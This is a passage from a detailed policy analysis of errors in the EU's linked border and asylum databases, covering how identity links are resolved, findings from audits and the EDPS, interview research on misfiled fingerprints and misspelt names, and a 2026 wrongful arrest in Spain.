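The fingerprints match on the links to Rim, which rules out green and leaves white or red. White would mean that one woman has two identities for a good reason, and red that she has them without one. The biometrics differ on the link to Samia's own visa file, and both green and red then mean two different people. The official therefore cannot record that Samia and Rim are two women, or that both of Samia's records belong to one woman.

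Samia's photograph might expose the error, since VIS and the rebuilt Eurodac both hold facial images. But the regulation treats biometric data as either the same or different, and has no rule for cases where the face and fingerprints give different results. It also requires the official to assess each link separately, even though the best evidence of a clerical error is that the links contradict each other.

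If the official chooses red, the repository adds Samia's asylum data to Rim's file. If the official leaves the link yellow, Samia will face the same questions at the next office. Correcting the error takes some initiative. The official has to suspect the visa file and get the consulate's authority to swap the fingerprints back, which would trigger a fresh check. Slovakia's delegation, in comments compiled by the Council of the EU, pointed out that each database has its own channel for messages between countries, but officials resolving a link have no common channel.

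### The Fundamental Rights Agency's objections

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory body, foresaw several of these problems while the legislators were still negotiating. It sent *Interoperability and fundamental rights implications* to the European Parliament in April 2018, and the legislators acted on some of its advice.

FRA warned that police searches of the repository by name and birth date would produce many false matches, especially for people without papers. It wanted to allow searches only by biometrics or travel document. The legislators accepted this in part. Police may search only if they can't identify someone, have specific doubts about the person's identity or papers, or are dealing with someone who can't or won't cooperate. They must start with biometrics taken live, and may use identity data such as a name only when the biometrics are unusable or the search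 "fails". The regulation doesn't define failure. If it includes a search that finds nobody, a man who is in none of the databases can still be matched by name to someone else. The preamble describes this fallback as a search by identity data together with a travel document, but the binding article also allows identity data alone. FRA had also asked for precise purposes to be set at EU level, but the legislators left those to national law.

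The adopted chapter includes very little of what FRA wanted on ETIAS. FRA pointed out that nobody verifies what applicants enter, and gave the example of a husband who fills in his wife's application wrongly to stop her travelling. Without biometrics to settle the matter, a yellow link could remain until she reached the border. FRA wanted the system to flag links that came from inconsistent ETIAS data. The chapter includes no such flag, though the official can see that ETIAS is one of the sources.

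FRA's research had also found that officials tend to read inconsistent data as fraud. They suspected asylum applicants of hiding their identity and usually treated the other country's registration as the correct one, even though overworked clerks, transcription errors and weak civil registers cause the same inconsistencies. FRA therefore wanted any authority to be required to correct a red link if it had evidence that the link was wrong. The legislators agreed, except that for the sensitive SIS alerts the authority must inform the SIRENE bureau, which then decides. The main protection against making a mistake in the first place is the traveller's chance to explain. FRA had requested this too, but the legislators made it binding only for the authorities that create EES files.

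FRA expected two things to make the problem worse: border guards would be under pressure to clear links quickly so that queues stayed short and travellers caught their flights, and officers across Europe would have very different levels of training. FRA proposed a central authority in each country, with staff trained in fundamental rights, to guide and monitor the officials who verify links. The legislators didn't adopt this, and the decisions remain with border, visa, ETIAS and SIRENE staff.

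The draft would have obliged guards to send every traveller with a yellow or red link to a second-line check, a longer examination away from the booth. FRA called this disproportionate, and the legislators removed it. The guard must now consult the repository or SIS and carry out whatever verification is needed to decide the link's colour. FRA had wanted to go further, suggesting that the guard could let the traveller go and tell her which authority to contact later. Because the guard still has to decide the colour, a busy one may well send her to the second line anyway.

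FRA also predicted that women who changed their surnames, dual nationals and people with very common names would face more checks than others. It asked for an explicit ban on discrimination in the article that delegated the similarity rules, but the legislators addressed discrimination only in the preamble. The Commission later largely addressed the surname problem by counting names at birth, as FRA had suggested. The rules do less for dual nationals. If a woman with Brazilian and Canadian passports is registered once on each, her two records have no nationality in common. Even if her name, birth date and fingerprints all match, the rules don't treat her identity data as the same, and she will probably get a yellow link.

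The legislators rejected FRA's request to keep criminal-records data out of the repository. FRA was concerned that an officer who saw a link would learn that a person had a conviction, even without the right to consult criminal records. Any authority with access to one of the databases connected by a red link can see which databases hold the linked data. If the link is false, the officer learns of a conviction that belongs to somebody else.

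### How far a human decision protects

eu-LISA has answered concerns about false positives by pointing to the framework's safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *EU border agency says biometrics interoperability framework includes robust safeguards*. The most important safeguard in the regulation is that a person, and not the machine, confirms a red link. Even then, no legal consequence may follow from the link alone. The preamble adds that neither a yellow nor a red link is in itself a ground for refusing entry.

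This protects people from mistaken fraud accusations based on the software's results, but it doesn't apply to white links, most of which no official will check. Suppose Amina and Amira are identical twins. They share a surname, birth date, nationality and sex, and their first names differ by one letter, which counts as similar under the Commission's rules. Amina has a visa file, and Amira, who also travels on a visa, has an EES file. The EES keeps a facial image of visa holders but no fingerprints, so the software can compare only the sisters' faces, which is often not enough to tell identical twins apart. It would make a white link and combine their data in one file. An officer authorised to see both databases who searched for Amina would also get Amira's records.

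Aliases create a similar risk. SIS can list a stolen identity as an alias of the person who stole it, and the software includes aliases when it compares names. The victim's data can then be "the same" as the thief's. If she applies for an ETIAS authorisation with a passport that the alert also lists, the rules call for a white link between her and the thief. SIS has a separate procedure for adding a victim's details to an alert, which should help an officer who reads the alert carefully.

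For yellow links, the protection depends on whether the person is there to explain. Norway's delegation noted that the detector starts only when a guard commits the traveller's data to the EES. The guard may not do that until after deciding on entry, so the link would appear once the traveller had left the booth. Sweden's delegation argued that the law already lets guards create the file earlier, since otherwise the 12-hour limit would be pointless and the work on links would be mere file maintenance. According to the Council of the EU's *Implementation of Interoperability* (2025), Belgium, worried about queues, asked the Commission to examine starting the detector earlier, and eu-LISA had already presented a technical solution for this. If the member states don't settle the question, Priya may have left before she can show her marriage certificate.

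In the first year, the person whose records are linked will almost certainly not be in front of the officer who resolves the link. The Frontex unit will resolve links from an office, and it will also compare records already stored in the EES, VIS, Eurodac and SIS, many of them about people who are nowhere near a border. Sweden noted that a guard with the traveller in front of them can ask follow-up questions, which a back office cannot do directly.

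The rule against acting on a red link alone is also narrower than it sounds. The detector automatically notifies the authorities responsible for the linked records. According to the preamble, border guards should take the data behind the link into account when deciding whether someone meets the entry conditions. Any legal consequence must rest on "the relevant data on that person", but in Samia's case, the official who chose red has already decided that Rim's alert is data on Samia.

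## Audits and operating reports on the EU databases

The detector has not started operating, but SIS, VIS and Eurodac have run for years, and two EU bodies have audited them. The European Court of Auditors, which examines whether EU spending achieves its aims, looked at how well the databases support border guards. The EDPS inspects how eu-LISA handles the personal data in them. Neither has published a figure for how often a record holds another person's data.

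### What the Court of Auditors examined

The European Court of Auditors' *EU information systems supporting border control* (2019) examined whether five systems helped border guards work efficiently: SIS, VIS, Eurodac, Eurosur (through which countries share reports of events at the border) and the national systems that collect airline booking data. The auditors studied documents and statistics, visited border posts in Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland, and interviewed staff of the Commission, Frontex and eu-LISA. They also received 951 replies to a survey of border guards in 32 countries.

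These methods suit a question about efficiency, because they let the auditors see how guards worked and what slowed them down. The auditors do not describe checking a random sample of records against the people concerned, so they could give examples of bad data but no error rate.

The auditors found alerts in the Schengen Information System (SIS) with the first name in the surname field, and others with a missing or incomplete date of birth. A border guard who searches for a name may therefore get hundreds of results, most of them about other people, and have to check them by hand. The auditors warned that this slows the queue and makes it easier to overlook the person the police want.

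The Commission objected to the word "incomplete" because the law sets a minimum of data for every alert, and an alert that meets the minimum is legally complete. It assumed that an office which leaves out an optional detail doesn't have it. That is a fair defence of an office that doesn't know a birth date, since it shouldn't invent one, but it doesn't excuse putting a name in the wrong field. The guard gets the same long list of unrelated people whatever the reason for the gap.

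A border check against VIS is the main chance to notice a mistake like the consulate's, where a visa file holds someone else's fingerprints. Between October 2015 and September 2017, the five countries that issued the most visas issued nearly 18 million but made fewer than 14 million checks at their borders. Some travellers will have cancelled or entered through another country, but the auditors thought the gap could mean that guards don't check every visa. In Luxembourg and Finland, the national systems told guards that an error had occurred without giving the cause, although the central systems usually supply it. Guards who see many unexplained errors may be quicker to blame the scanner, as Samia's guard did.

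The auditors also cited evaluations that found differences between the central SIS database and the national copies that Poland and France use for searches, so two officers can search for the same person on the same day and get different results.

### Three million warnings

Since April 2017, eu-LISA's software has checked certain SIS alerts every month for signs of bad data, such as names badly converted from another alphabet or a word like "UNKNOWN" typed to get past a control. Each country receives a list of its own suspect alerts. The auditors counted about 3 million warnings in the monthly reports, against an average of 82 million records, and saw no significant fall over time.

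A warning means that an alert might not meet the quality rules and that somebody has to check it, so the 3.7% is not the share of SIS alerts that are wrong. The Commission added that the total includes alerts that countries have already checked and found to be correct, because an alert stays on the list for as long as it exists.

Suppose a country checks 100,000 suspect alerts, confirms 70,000 and corrects 30,000. Its total of suspect alerts falls by only 30,000. If its officers enter 30,000 new suspect alerts in the same period, the total stays the same, as it would if the country had checked no alerts and entered no new ones.

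The total is also a poor guide to alerts on people. SIS held 94.6 million alerts in 2025, of which only 2 million concerned people, according to eu-LISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). The rest concerned objects, and most alerts in the auditors' figures for 2017 were for lost or stolen documents. Unless SIS held far more alerts on people in 2019 than in 2025, many of the 3 million warnings must have been about objects, or some alerts must have produced several warnings.

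The software can't detect a mistake that looks normal. A wrong date of birth in the right format would probably pass, and so would Samia's fingerprints under Rim's name. The number of errors in SIS could be lower or higher than the number of warnings.

### From an incomplete alert to a false suspect

The European Court of Auditors' most direct evidence that errors in one system cause errors in another concerns airline passengers. Airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which compares the names with police databases, including SIS in most countries. The Court found that incomplete SIS alerts produce many false hits, each wrongly marking a passenger as a suspect. Staff must check every one by hand.

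Invented figures show why a few missing dates of birth can cause so many false hits. Suppose a unit compares 200 passengers on a flight with 2 million alerts on people, making 400 million comparisons. If the names of two different people match once in 10 million comparisons, names alone give 40 false hits for that flight. If every alert and booking also has a date of birth, and different people share one about once in 25,000 comparisons, the unit should expect about one false hit every 600 flights.

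If 10% of the alerts lack a date of birth, those 200,000 alerts cause about four false hits per flight, while the 1.8 million complete ones still cause almost none. Nearly all of the unit's work then comes from the incomplete alerts, and the offices that wrote them may never hear about it, because staff in another country clear the false hits.

The fault lies partly with the bookings, which the auditors noted may contain as little as a name and a flight number. The Commission called most booking data "insufficient, irrelevant and sometimes too unreliable" for checks against SIS, and pointed out that bookings for flights within the EU lack dates of birth from official documents. In the example, if bookings have no dates of birth, there are 40 false hits per flight however complete the alerts are. The auditors didn't count the false hits or estimate how many came from SIS and how many from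 the bookings, so their finding shows how the error spreads but not how many passengers it affects.

France avoided the problem because it interpreted the SIS rules differently, as forbidding such searches. It compared passenger lists only with its national databases, so a suspect known to other countries but not to France would pass unnoticed.

Late records can also cause errors in other countries. Countries have 72 hours to take an asylum seeker's fingerprints and send them to Eurodac. At least one country had missed its deadline in every year since the system began in 2003, and in 2017 Spain took 30 days on average. Someone stopped at the Spanish border could reach another country and apply for asylum there before the prints arrived. Even if the matcher worked perfectly, the search in Eurodac would find nothing, and the second country would have to handle a claim that was Spain's responsibility.

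### Why nobody could force a correction

EU law made each country responsible for the accuracy of its own SIS alerts, and until 2018 it gave neither eu-LISA nor the Commission a role in checking them. A regulation that year required eu-LISA to run automatic quality checks on SIS, VIS and Eurodac and report the results, but neither body gained the power to make a country correct an alert on time.

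eu-LISA could not even see which alerts its software had flagged. Because of the data protection rules, the agency received only totals for each country and each type of alert. If a country had 50,000 warnings in March and 50,000 in April, eu-LISA couldn't tell whether they were the same ones. There is a good reason for this restriction, since an agency that runs a police database doesn't need its staff reading about suspects. But it left the overview with an agency that couldn't open the records, while each country could open only its own list.

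The Commission replied that it can still check whether countries have the structures to keep their data in order. Its main tool is the Schengen evaluation, in which experts from other countries and the Commission visit each country once every five years. The auditors found these visits thorough but the follow-up slow. Nearly two years could pass after a fault was found before the country first reported on fixing it, and there was no deadline for completing the fix.

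Poland had carried out 79% of its recommendations after two years and France 87% after four, while Italy, two years after its visit, was still working on 15%. As a last resort, the Council can recommend that a country bring back border checks with its neighbours, but nobody is likely to propose this over misspelt names.

The auditors recommended that eu-LISA add statistics on corrections to its monthly monitoring, and that the Commission press countries harder if the data didn't improve. The Commission accepted both recommendations, with a target date of the end of 2020.

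### The data protection supervisor's audits

The EDPS audits eu-LISA, not the consulates and police forces that enter the data. Its inspectors visited the agency's site in Strasbourg for two days at a time in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They also request documents before and after a visit, and asked for more than 140 for the 2025 inspection of Eurodac. eu-LISA may comment on a draft of the report before the EDPS adopts it. The agency must then produce a plan for carrying out the recommendations, and the EDPS decides when to close each one. The figures below come mainly from eu-LISA's *Data Protection Office Annual Work Report 2025* (2026).

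| System | Inspection | Subjects | Recommendations | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac, SIS and VIS | October 2022 | eu-LISA describes only the follow-up | 37 | EDPS had closed 33 |
| SIS | December 2023 | Security, access, incidents, networks, record-keeping, retention | 22 | EDPS had closed 14 |
| VIS | December 2024 | Security, operation, logs, retention | 44 | eu-LISA had sent evidence on 12 |
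| Eurodac | December 2025 | Security, storage and deletion, marking of data, access and correction, logs | None yet | Inspection just finished |

For SIS, the EDPS's *Audit Report on Large-Scale IT System Concerned* describes checks on controls such as access rights and incident management, and on whether eu-LISA follows the rules for keeping records and deleting old data. It lists no test of accuracy, but the EDPS has published only a summary, so the full report may contain more. The VIS inspection had much the same scope.

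The Eurodac inspection came closest to checking whether the records were accurate, because it covered the articles on correcting and erasing data. But an inspector can confirm that a correction procedure exists without knowing how many records need correcting. The inspection also assessed Eurodac against the 2013 law, and the rebuilt system replaced the old one six months later.

A narrow scope suits the EDPS's role. eu-LISA runs the machines but doesn't interview visa applicants or take their fingerprints, and an inspector in Strasbourg has no original application form to compare with the record.

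eu-LISA's follow-up has been uneven. *DPO Annual Work Report 2024* (Gimenez, 2025) describes missed deadlines and incomplete or inaccurate information sent to the EDPS during 2024. Encarna Gimenez was then eu-LISA's data protection officer, its internal adviser on data protection law. The agency also missed the three-month deadline for its plan on the SIS recommendations. In 2025, however, it delivered the VIS plan on time, and the number of closed recommendations from the 2022 audit rose from 21 to 33.

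### Who could have changed the record

The full SIS report remained confidential, but Bloomberg and Lighthouse Reports obtained it. According to Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025), the EDPS rated thousands of security problems "high" and found that an "excessive number" of accounts had administrator-level access to the database. Sixty-nine people who were not direct EU employees had access to SIS without the necessary security clearance.

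The contractor, Sopra Steria, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix reported problems, according to heise online's *EU border system SIS II with numerous security gaps*. Its contract required it to fix the most serious ones within two months of a patch's release. Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities* reports that the EDPS criticised eu-LISA for not telling its own management board about the gaps. The Commission said there was no evidence that anyone had obtained SIS data, according to Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025).

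Journalists mostly covered this as a hacking risk, but it also affects how officials trace an error. If an official suspects that the fingerprints in Rim's alert are not Rim's, the official needs to know who attached them, when, and from which file. A police officer who edits an alert normally does so through software that logs the user and the change. An administrator may be able to alter the database directly, and in some systems can alter the log as well. With more such accounts, more people could have made an unexplained change, and a log that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that no one did. None of the press accounts describes anyone altering SIS records or logs in this way.

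Logs also have to be kept long enough to trace old errors. A swapped fingerprint can go unnoticed until the traveller's next application, perhaps years later, and by then the log entry that identifies the clerk may be gone. The part of the VIS inspection that covers logs and how long eu-LISA keeps them is therefore the most useful for anyone tracing a wrong link.

Software changes can create errors that can't be traced through record logs, because changing how names are compared or how high a match must score may alter thousands of results without anyone editing a record. After an earlier Eurodac audit, the EDPS told eu-LISA to involve the data protection officer in approving changes that affect personal data. Gimenez reports that this involvement ended in April 2024 and that she asked how many changes had been made without it. In 2025 the agency assigned five changes to her successor. VIS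 fingerprint searches moved to the new shared matching service the same year.

### A test with known answers

eu-LISA has done one accuracy exercise that goes beyond security and procedure. In July 2024, seven biometric experts from Italy, Greece, Spain, Hungary and Frontex met in Strasbourg to examine and label biometric data for the shared matching service. Their labels formed a "ground truth" database, a set of cases in which people have settled the right answer, so that the agency could compare the software's results with it.

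eu-LISA consulted the EDPS about the exercise in July 2021 and received approval in August 2022. In July 2024 the EDPS asked for a detailed report on the results and a clearer explanation of the difference between a matching score and the threshold above which the software declares a match. The second request matters because the error rate depends on the threshold.

The exercise audited only the matcher, so it can show how often the software confuses two people's fingerprints, but not how often a clerk filed good fingerprints under the wrong name. The Commission overlooked the same kind of error when it told the Court of Auditors that false positives were "not an issue for VIS" because the system generally holds ten good-quality fingerprints. Samia's prints could be of excellent quality and still be filed under the wrong name.

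### Whether the 2019 problems persist

Newer operating reports don't show how often searches return the wrong person's record, because eu-LISA judges SIS, VIS and Eurodac by availability and response time. In 2025, SIS handled 17.7 billion searches, was available 99.92% of the time and met its response target in 99.50% of cases.

In June 2025, eu-LISA's staff briefed the committee of data protection authorities that supervises SIS about data quality in SIS, VIS and the linking components. In December they gave Eurodac's supervisors figures on false hits. The agency's report on its data protection work mentions both briefings but doesn't include the numbers.

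The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, tried to assess how people's rights work under SIS. The data that countries reported varied too much for the board to draw conclusions, according to Statewatch's *EU states failing to uphold immigration data safeguards*.

In 2025, only 0.07% of SIS searches, about 12 million, used biometrics. The rest used text such as names, birth dates and document numbers, and many were for objects. This is indirect evidence that officers still depend heavily on the fields that the auditors found incomplete. Until eu-LISA or the Commission publishes evidence to the contrary, it is reasonable to assume that the long lists of false hits persist, though fuller alerts and better search software may have shortened them.

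### The start of the Entry/Exit System

The EES should avoid some of these problems, because border guards create its records in front of the traveller, but its start created others. The EU let countries introduce the system gradually. From 12 October 2025, each country had to register travellers at one or more of its crossing points. Biometrics had to work at those points after 60 days, and at half of all crossing points after 90. The system became fully operational on 10 April 2026.

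For six months, a traveller could enter through a crossing point that used the EES and leave through one that didn't. Suppose Grace, who needs a visa, did this in November 2025. Her file would show an entry but no exit. By February, software that counts days would show a stay of more than 90 days, although she went home after two weeks. Consulates can now consult the EES before issuing a visa, so the missing exit could count against her next application.

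The EDPS anticipated this kind of risk in September 2025, when it advised the Commission on draft guidance for national authorities. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its recommendations dealt with incomplete or inaccurate data. They covered how far officials could trust the automatic calculators, the risk that other offices and databases would draw on faulty records, and how to respond when travellers asked for a correction. Interviews with officials and travellers will be needed to find out how well the guidance worked.

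Outages can leave the same kind of gap. The EES was available 98.13% of the time in 2025 and had three critical incidents. If eu-LISA measured availability from the system's start in October to the end of December, the EES was down for about 36 hours. eu-LISA could not measure response time because of a technical limitation.

When the system is down or the queue is too long, staff must choose between holding people back and letting them through with a partial record or none. More than half of the guards in the Court of Auditors' survey had at some point been unable to consult the databases when deciding whether to let someone in.

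Records without biometrics are harder for software to match later. If Grace's file has no photograph and she returns with a new passport, the guard can search for it only by her name, birth date and nationality. The guard may miss it and open a second file, while the first still shows her in Europe. The detector won't flag the duplicate, because it doesn't compare EES files with each other.

The opposite error is also possible, because the software can sometimes create a white link automatically without biometrics. If an impostor entered on Grace's old passport at a crossing point that was not yet taking photographs, the software could link that entry to her visa file as belonging to the same person.

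These gaps won't disappear quickly, because the EES keeps travellers' data for three years. The file of someone who came once in autumn 2025 should still be there in autumn 2028, by which time eu-LISA expects the linking framework to be complete. The Frontex unit that reviews the stored records will have to decide some of these files on names and passports alone.

### Auditing the links themselves

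The EDPS inspections, the monthly SIS warnings and the matcher test are all component audits, each of which examines one system on its own. A link audit samples the links between systems and checks whether each is true. If Samia applies for asylum and an official marks the link to Rim's file red, every component could still pass its own audit.

| Check | Question | Result in Samia's case |
|---|---|---|
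| Visa record | Are the fields complete and the fingerprints clear? | Pass |
| Security and logs | Did an authorised clerk make the entry, and is it in the log? | Pass |
| Matcher | Do both sets of prints come from the same fingers? | Pass |
| Police alert | Did Rim overstay, and did the right office enter the alert? | Pass |
| Link | Do the linked records describe the same woman? | Fail |

A link audit would start with a random sample, drawn separately for each colour of link and each pair of databases. Separate samples are needed because red links will probably be rare and do the most harm. Suppose 1% of 900,000 white links are wrong, and 20% of 10,000 red links are wrong. The overall error rate would be only 1.2%, even though 2,000 red links would be false accusations. Auditors should therefore report each group's rate. To get the overall rate, they multiply each group's rate by its share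 of all links and add the results.

Checking about 1,500 links per group would be enough to measure an error rate near 1% to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence. Ten pairs of databases would require 15,000 links for a single colour. At half an hour per link, the work would take 7,500 hours, or between four and five people working for a year. That seems affordable for a framework of this size, although difficult cases would take far longer.

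The reviewers need evidence that the original decision didn't use. If they look at the same two fingerprint sets as the software, they will agree with it about Samia. They should ask the authority that created each record for the application form and a copy of the passport. They should also compare faces where the link relied on fingerprints, and contact the person if that is safe and lawful. They shouldn't know the link's colour until they have decided.

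Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the error rate an audit reports. If 1% of links are false and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the true ones, the audit will report that about 2% are false, double the real figure. Having two people review each link independently, and including some test cases with known answers, would show how large this effect is.

Auditors also have to look for missing links, which a sample of existing links cannot contain. Travellers who entered on a short-stay visa are a convenient test group because each should have both an EES file and a VIS file. Auditors could sample these travellers' EES files and check how often the detector had found the matching VIS file.

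For every false link, the auditors should record the source of the error, such as a clerk, a missing field, the matcher or the official who chose the link's colour. They should also record how many other records became linked through the false link, how long it lasted, and whether a correction reached every database. Results by nationality, sex and age would show whether some groups are affected by most of the errors, as the face recognition tests suggest they might be.

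The European Parliament and Council already require the EDPS to audit, at least every four years, how eu-LISA, the ETIAS Central Unit and Europol process personal data under the linking rules. These audits don't have to cover the national officials who will settle most yellow links. eu-LISA's restricted view of SIS also shows how hard it can be for one body to see everything it needs.

A joint inspection could avoid this problem. The EDPS inspected Europol in July 2025 with experts from national data protection authorities, and the same arrangement would let experts from each country open their own country's files.

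The published results should include the number of links of each colour for each pair of databases, the sample sizes, the error rates with their margins of uncertainty, the origins of the errors and the time taken to correct them. The EDPS has good reason to keep security audit details confidential, because they could help an intruder. The share of red links that are wrong would not help an intruder, and a traveller contesting a red link could show that figure to a judge.

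## Interviews, field research and individual cases

When a consular clerk puts one woman's fingerprints into another woman's file, an inspector in Strasbourg can't see the mistake. The clerk's colleagues may notice it, and the woman will find out if an officer stops her. Researchers for FRA's *Under watchful eyes* (2018) interviewed people in both positions in 2016, when only SIS, VIS and Eurodac were running.

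### What officials told the researchers

The research teams worked in Belgium, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. They interviewed 160 people who use the databases or advise those recorded in them, including police officers, border guards, consular staff, asylum officials and lawyers. They also interviewed 104 asylum seekers and other migrants, and 22 outside experts. Separate surveys covered 160 border guards, 137 consular staff and contractors, and 584 visa applicants.

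About half of the border and visa officials interviewed mentioned data-entry mistakes, according to FRA. In the survey of border guards, 69% of respondents said that they or a colleague had sometimes or often found wrong or outdated personal data in VIS, and 64% said the same of SIS. More than 60% had failed at least once in the past year to find a visa applicant who should have been in VIS, and more than a quarter had failed more than ten times.

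None of this gives an error rate. Suppose a guard and a colleague each check 2,000 visa files a year for three years, or 12,000 in total. If one file in 10,000 is wrong and they notice every error, the chance that they have noticed at least one is about 70%, close to the survey's figure for VIS. If one file in 100 is wrong but they notice only one error in 100, the chance is the same. The survey result would be about the same in both cases, although the second has 100 times as many errors.

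The sample was also small and uneven. The teams surveyed guards at one crossing point per country, with 33 guards at Terespol in Poland and five at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. The interviews are better evidence of how errors happen, because people in different countries described the same errors.

### How the records went wrong

Many errors began with a name or a date. A Swedish provider of legal assistance told the researchers that most of its clients had passed through other EU countries without an interpreter, although they couldn't read Latin letters. Most said no officer had asked for their date of birth. Afghans who were asked mostly gave an age or a year in the Persian calendar. Almost none of the clients knew what the officer had written down.

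Suppose an Afghan boy arrives in September 2015 and gives his birth year as 1376 in the Afghan calendar, which ran from March 1997 to March 1998. He may be 17 or 18. A clerk who converts the year to 1997 and fills in 1 January for the missing day and month registers him as an adult. When he gives a different date in Sweden, officials there are likely to believe the earlier record, and as an adult he is more likely to face transfer back to the country that registered him.

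Mistakes in identity records spread even without linked databases, because officials copy them. If Sweden granted asylum under a misspelt name, the misspelling went onto the refugee travel document and possibly onto later citizenship papers. Refugees then had trouble proving they were related to their families. Some waited to ask for a correction until they no longer feared for their residence permits.

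Interviewees in all six countries also knew of fingerprints filed under the wrong person. Polish consulates attached a mother's fingerprints to her child's visa application. At a Belgian consulate, staff handled two applications at once with one fingerprint reader and switched the prints, which is what happened to Samia and Rim. The official who described it thought small embassies might have the same problem, because "they have so many applications that things get messed up".

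Other records were correct at first and became wrong later. A Mexican man told the researchers that in 2006 Italy had banned him from entry for ten years. In 2013 he received a Swedish residence permit because he had married a Swedish citizen, but nobody deleted the Italian alert. Guards questioned him for 10 to 20 minutes at every border check. Spain had at least 12 cases of undeleted bans in a year and a half.

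| Mistake | What interviewees described | Likely effect of a later link |
|---|---|---|
| Name misspelt or converted differently | No interpreter, and an applicant who can't read Latin letters | Small if the spelling is a known variant or one letter off; otherwise a yellow link |
| First name and surname swapped | Officials unfamiliar with naming customs | Small, because the rules treat swapped names as similar |
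| Birth date guessed | An age or a Persian year in place of a date | Often a yellow link, which can make the applicant look dishonest |
| Fingerprints in another person's file | Mix-ups at Polish and Belgian consulates | Connects one person to another's name, visa and alerts |
| Entry ban not deleted | The Italian ban on the Mexican man | Brings an outdated entry to the attention of more offices |

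Misfiled fingerprints are the most dangerous of these mistakes, because software and officials both rely on fingerprints to settle doubts about names.

Some countries let people check what officials write about them. Finnish asylum applicants sign a form containing their personal data, and German police ask people about obvious misspellings. Such checks would help the Afghan boy if he could read the form. They wouldn't help Samia, because she could confirm her name and passport number but couldn't tell whose fingerprints the clerk had attached.

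### Why a match is hard to disprove

The officials FRA interviewed saw biometrics, particularly fingerprints, as a very effective way to avoid identification errors. Courts have taken a similar view. In 2011, three asylum applicants in the United Kingdom contested their transfer to another EU country, saying they had had no chance to challenge the fingerprint evidence. The High Court of England and Wales ruled that a Eurodac match normally meets the government's burden of proof without further evidence, so the applicants had to prove that the match was wrong.

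The ruling is reasonable about the matching software, since fingerprint experts check Eurodac matches and countries reported only 72 false hits in 2016. But if a clerk filed good prints under the wrong number, an expert would still confirm the match. A court that accepts the match as proof of where someone applied for asylum also assumes that the clerk filed the prints correctly.

Applicants cannot run their own fingerprint tests. A Swedish lawyer told researchers that she had nobody to ask for technical advice and that the authorities controlled the documents. She also said that challenging a false match would take a lot of unpaid work, and she would rather spend that time on a client who needed a permit to stay.

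Officials tended to read inconsistent data as fraud, and some also suspected people with worn or injured fingertips of damaging them on purpose. Yet 70% of the consular staff who had trouble taking fingerprints named skin texture or injuries as a cause. In SIS cases, the usual assumption was that a person who disputed a match was committing identity fraud.

Polish border guards, however, said that they gave more weight to a traveller's documents than to the database. A second database can also help if it confirms what the person says. Refugees who fled without papers and have never applied for a visa are the least likely to have documents or a second record to support them.

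### How Dutch officials join records

Interviews record what officials remember, so researchers also have to watch them work to see how they decide that two records belong to one person. Van Rossem's *From registration to re-identification*, a chapter of the University of Twente thesis *Finding blind spots*, draws on fieldwork and interviews at the Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service and at the company that supplies its matching software. Staff at the service have to find the same applicant's file repeatedly as a case progresses. They may be dealing with the applicant in person, by phone or through a posted form, so the quality of the details they search with varies.

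The software returns possible matches, but staff found it hard to understand how it calculated the results. They had to change their search terms and try again. When a search misses an existing file, the same person can end up with two files, and finding and merging duplicates takes a lot of work. Van Rossem argues that the software moves some of the skill of identifying people from the staff to the supplier, and can shift the burden of failed searches to other parts of the bureaucracy.

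Names can be unreliable from the start. When someone refuses to give a name or gives one that officials doubt, the Dutch authorities may enter a label made up of "NN", a region code, the person's sex, and the date and time of registration. If the person later gives a real name elsewhere, only the biometrics will connect the two records, and under the detector's rules the link will be yellow. Van Rossem also describes research by Annalisa Pelizza at a Greek border, where an applicant, a police officer and a translator worked out together how to write an Arabic name in Latin letters, and their version became the official one.

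The Dutch service and its partner agencies already use data from EU systems to connect files that seemed unrelated, so misfiled fingerprints in VIS could lead Dutch officials to join two women's files even though the detector isn't running. The study covers one agency and doesn't count wrong merges, but it shows that officials make links by hand and may not understand the reasons for a match.

### An arrest in Spain

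On 12 August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man at a campsite in Gandia, near Valencia. *Víctima de una suplantación de identidad* (Pérez Medina, 2026) names him as Raof D. and reports that the authorities mistook him for Kamel K., a Moroccan citizen wanted in Austria for alleged fraud. Raof D. says his identity has been misused since 2015. Noticia's *Турист приехал в Испанию отдыхать и почти два месяца просидел в тюрьме* (2026) adds that he is a French and Algerian citizen, that he reported the identity theft in 2017, and that his height differs from the suspect's by ten centimetres.

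The height difference and documents placing him elsewhere at the time of the crimes were not enough to get him released. A DNA comparison finally showed that he and the suspect were different people, and he left prison on 6 October after 55 days. His lawyer is preparing a claim for compensation.

The error probably entered the Austrian case when the fraudster used Raof D.'s personal details. An Austrian request for arrest would normally reach a Spanish police officer through SIS. If this one did, the officer would have seen details that matched a genuine identity document, so the arrest could have happened without a fault in the database or the search. The authorities' reliance on DNA suggests that the request came without usable fingerprints, or that nobody compared them promptly. A release in Spain doesn't correct the Austrian record, so another police check could lead to another arrest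 unless the Austrian authorities change it.

### The SIS rules on similar and stolen identities

The Schengen Information System (SIS) has one rule for people with similar data and another for victims of identity theft. The rule for similar data, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1862* (2018), applies when a country enters an alert and finds that SIS already has one on a person with the same description. The country's SIRENE bureau must contact the other country within 12 hours so that they can check whether the alerts concern the same person. If they concern two people, the bureau adds whatever data officers need to tell them apart.

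This protects people with similar details only if both are in SIS. Of the two South Korean men named Kim Min-jun, only one had an alert, so the rule would never apply to them. The other man would have to explain himself at the border. Border guards told FRA's researchers about travellers who were told at the border that a country they had never visited had banned them. Follow-up questions usually resolved the confusion, but the traveller had to show that the alert was about someone else.

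When the subject of an alert has misused another person's identity, the European Union requires the country that entered the alert to add the victim's data to it, if the victim agrees. The data can include photographs, fingerprints, document numbers and parents' names. Officers may use the data only to distinguish the victim from the wanted person and to let the victim prove who they are. The victim can ask for the data to be removed at any time.

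The rule could have spared Raof D. most of his time in prison, because officers could have compared his fingerprints with the ones he had supplied. But a victim first has to discover the theft, and the information then has to reach the country that entered the alert, which doesn't necessarily happen when a victim reports the theft to the local police. The European Commission advises people who suspect misuse to tell their national contact point for access to SIS.

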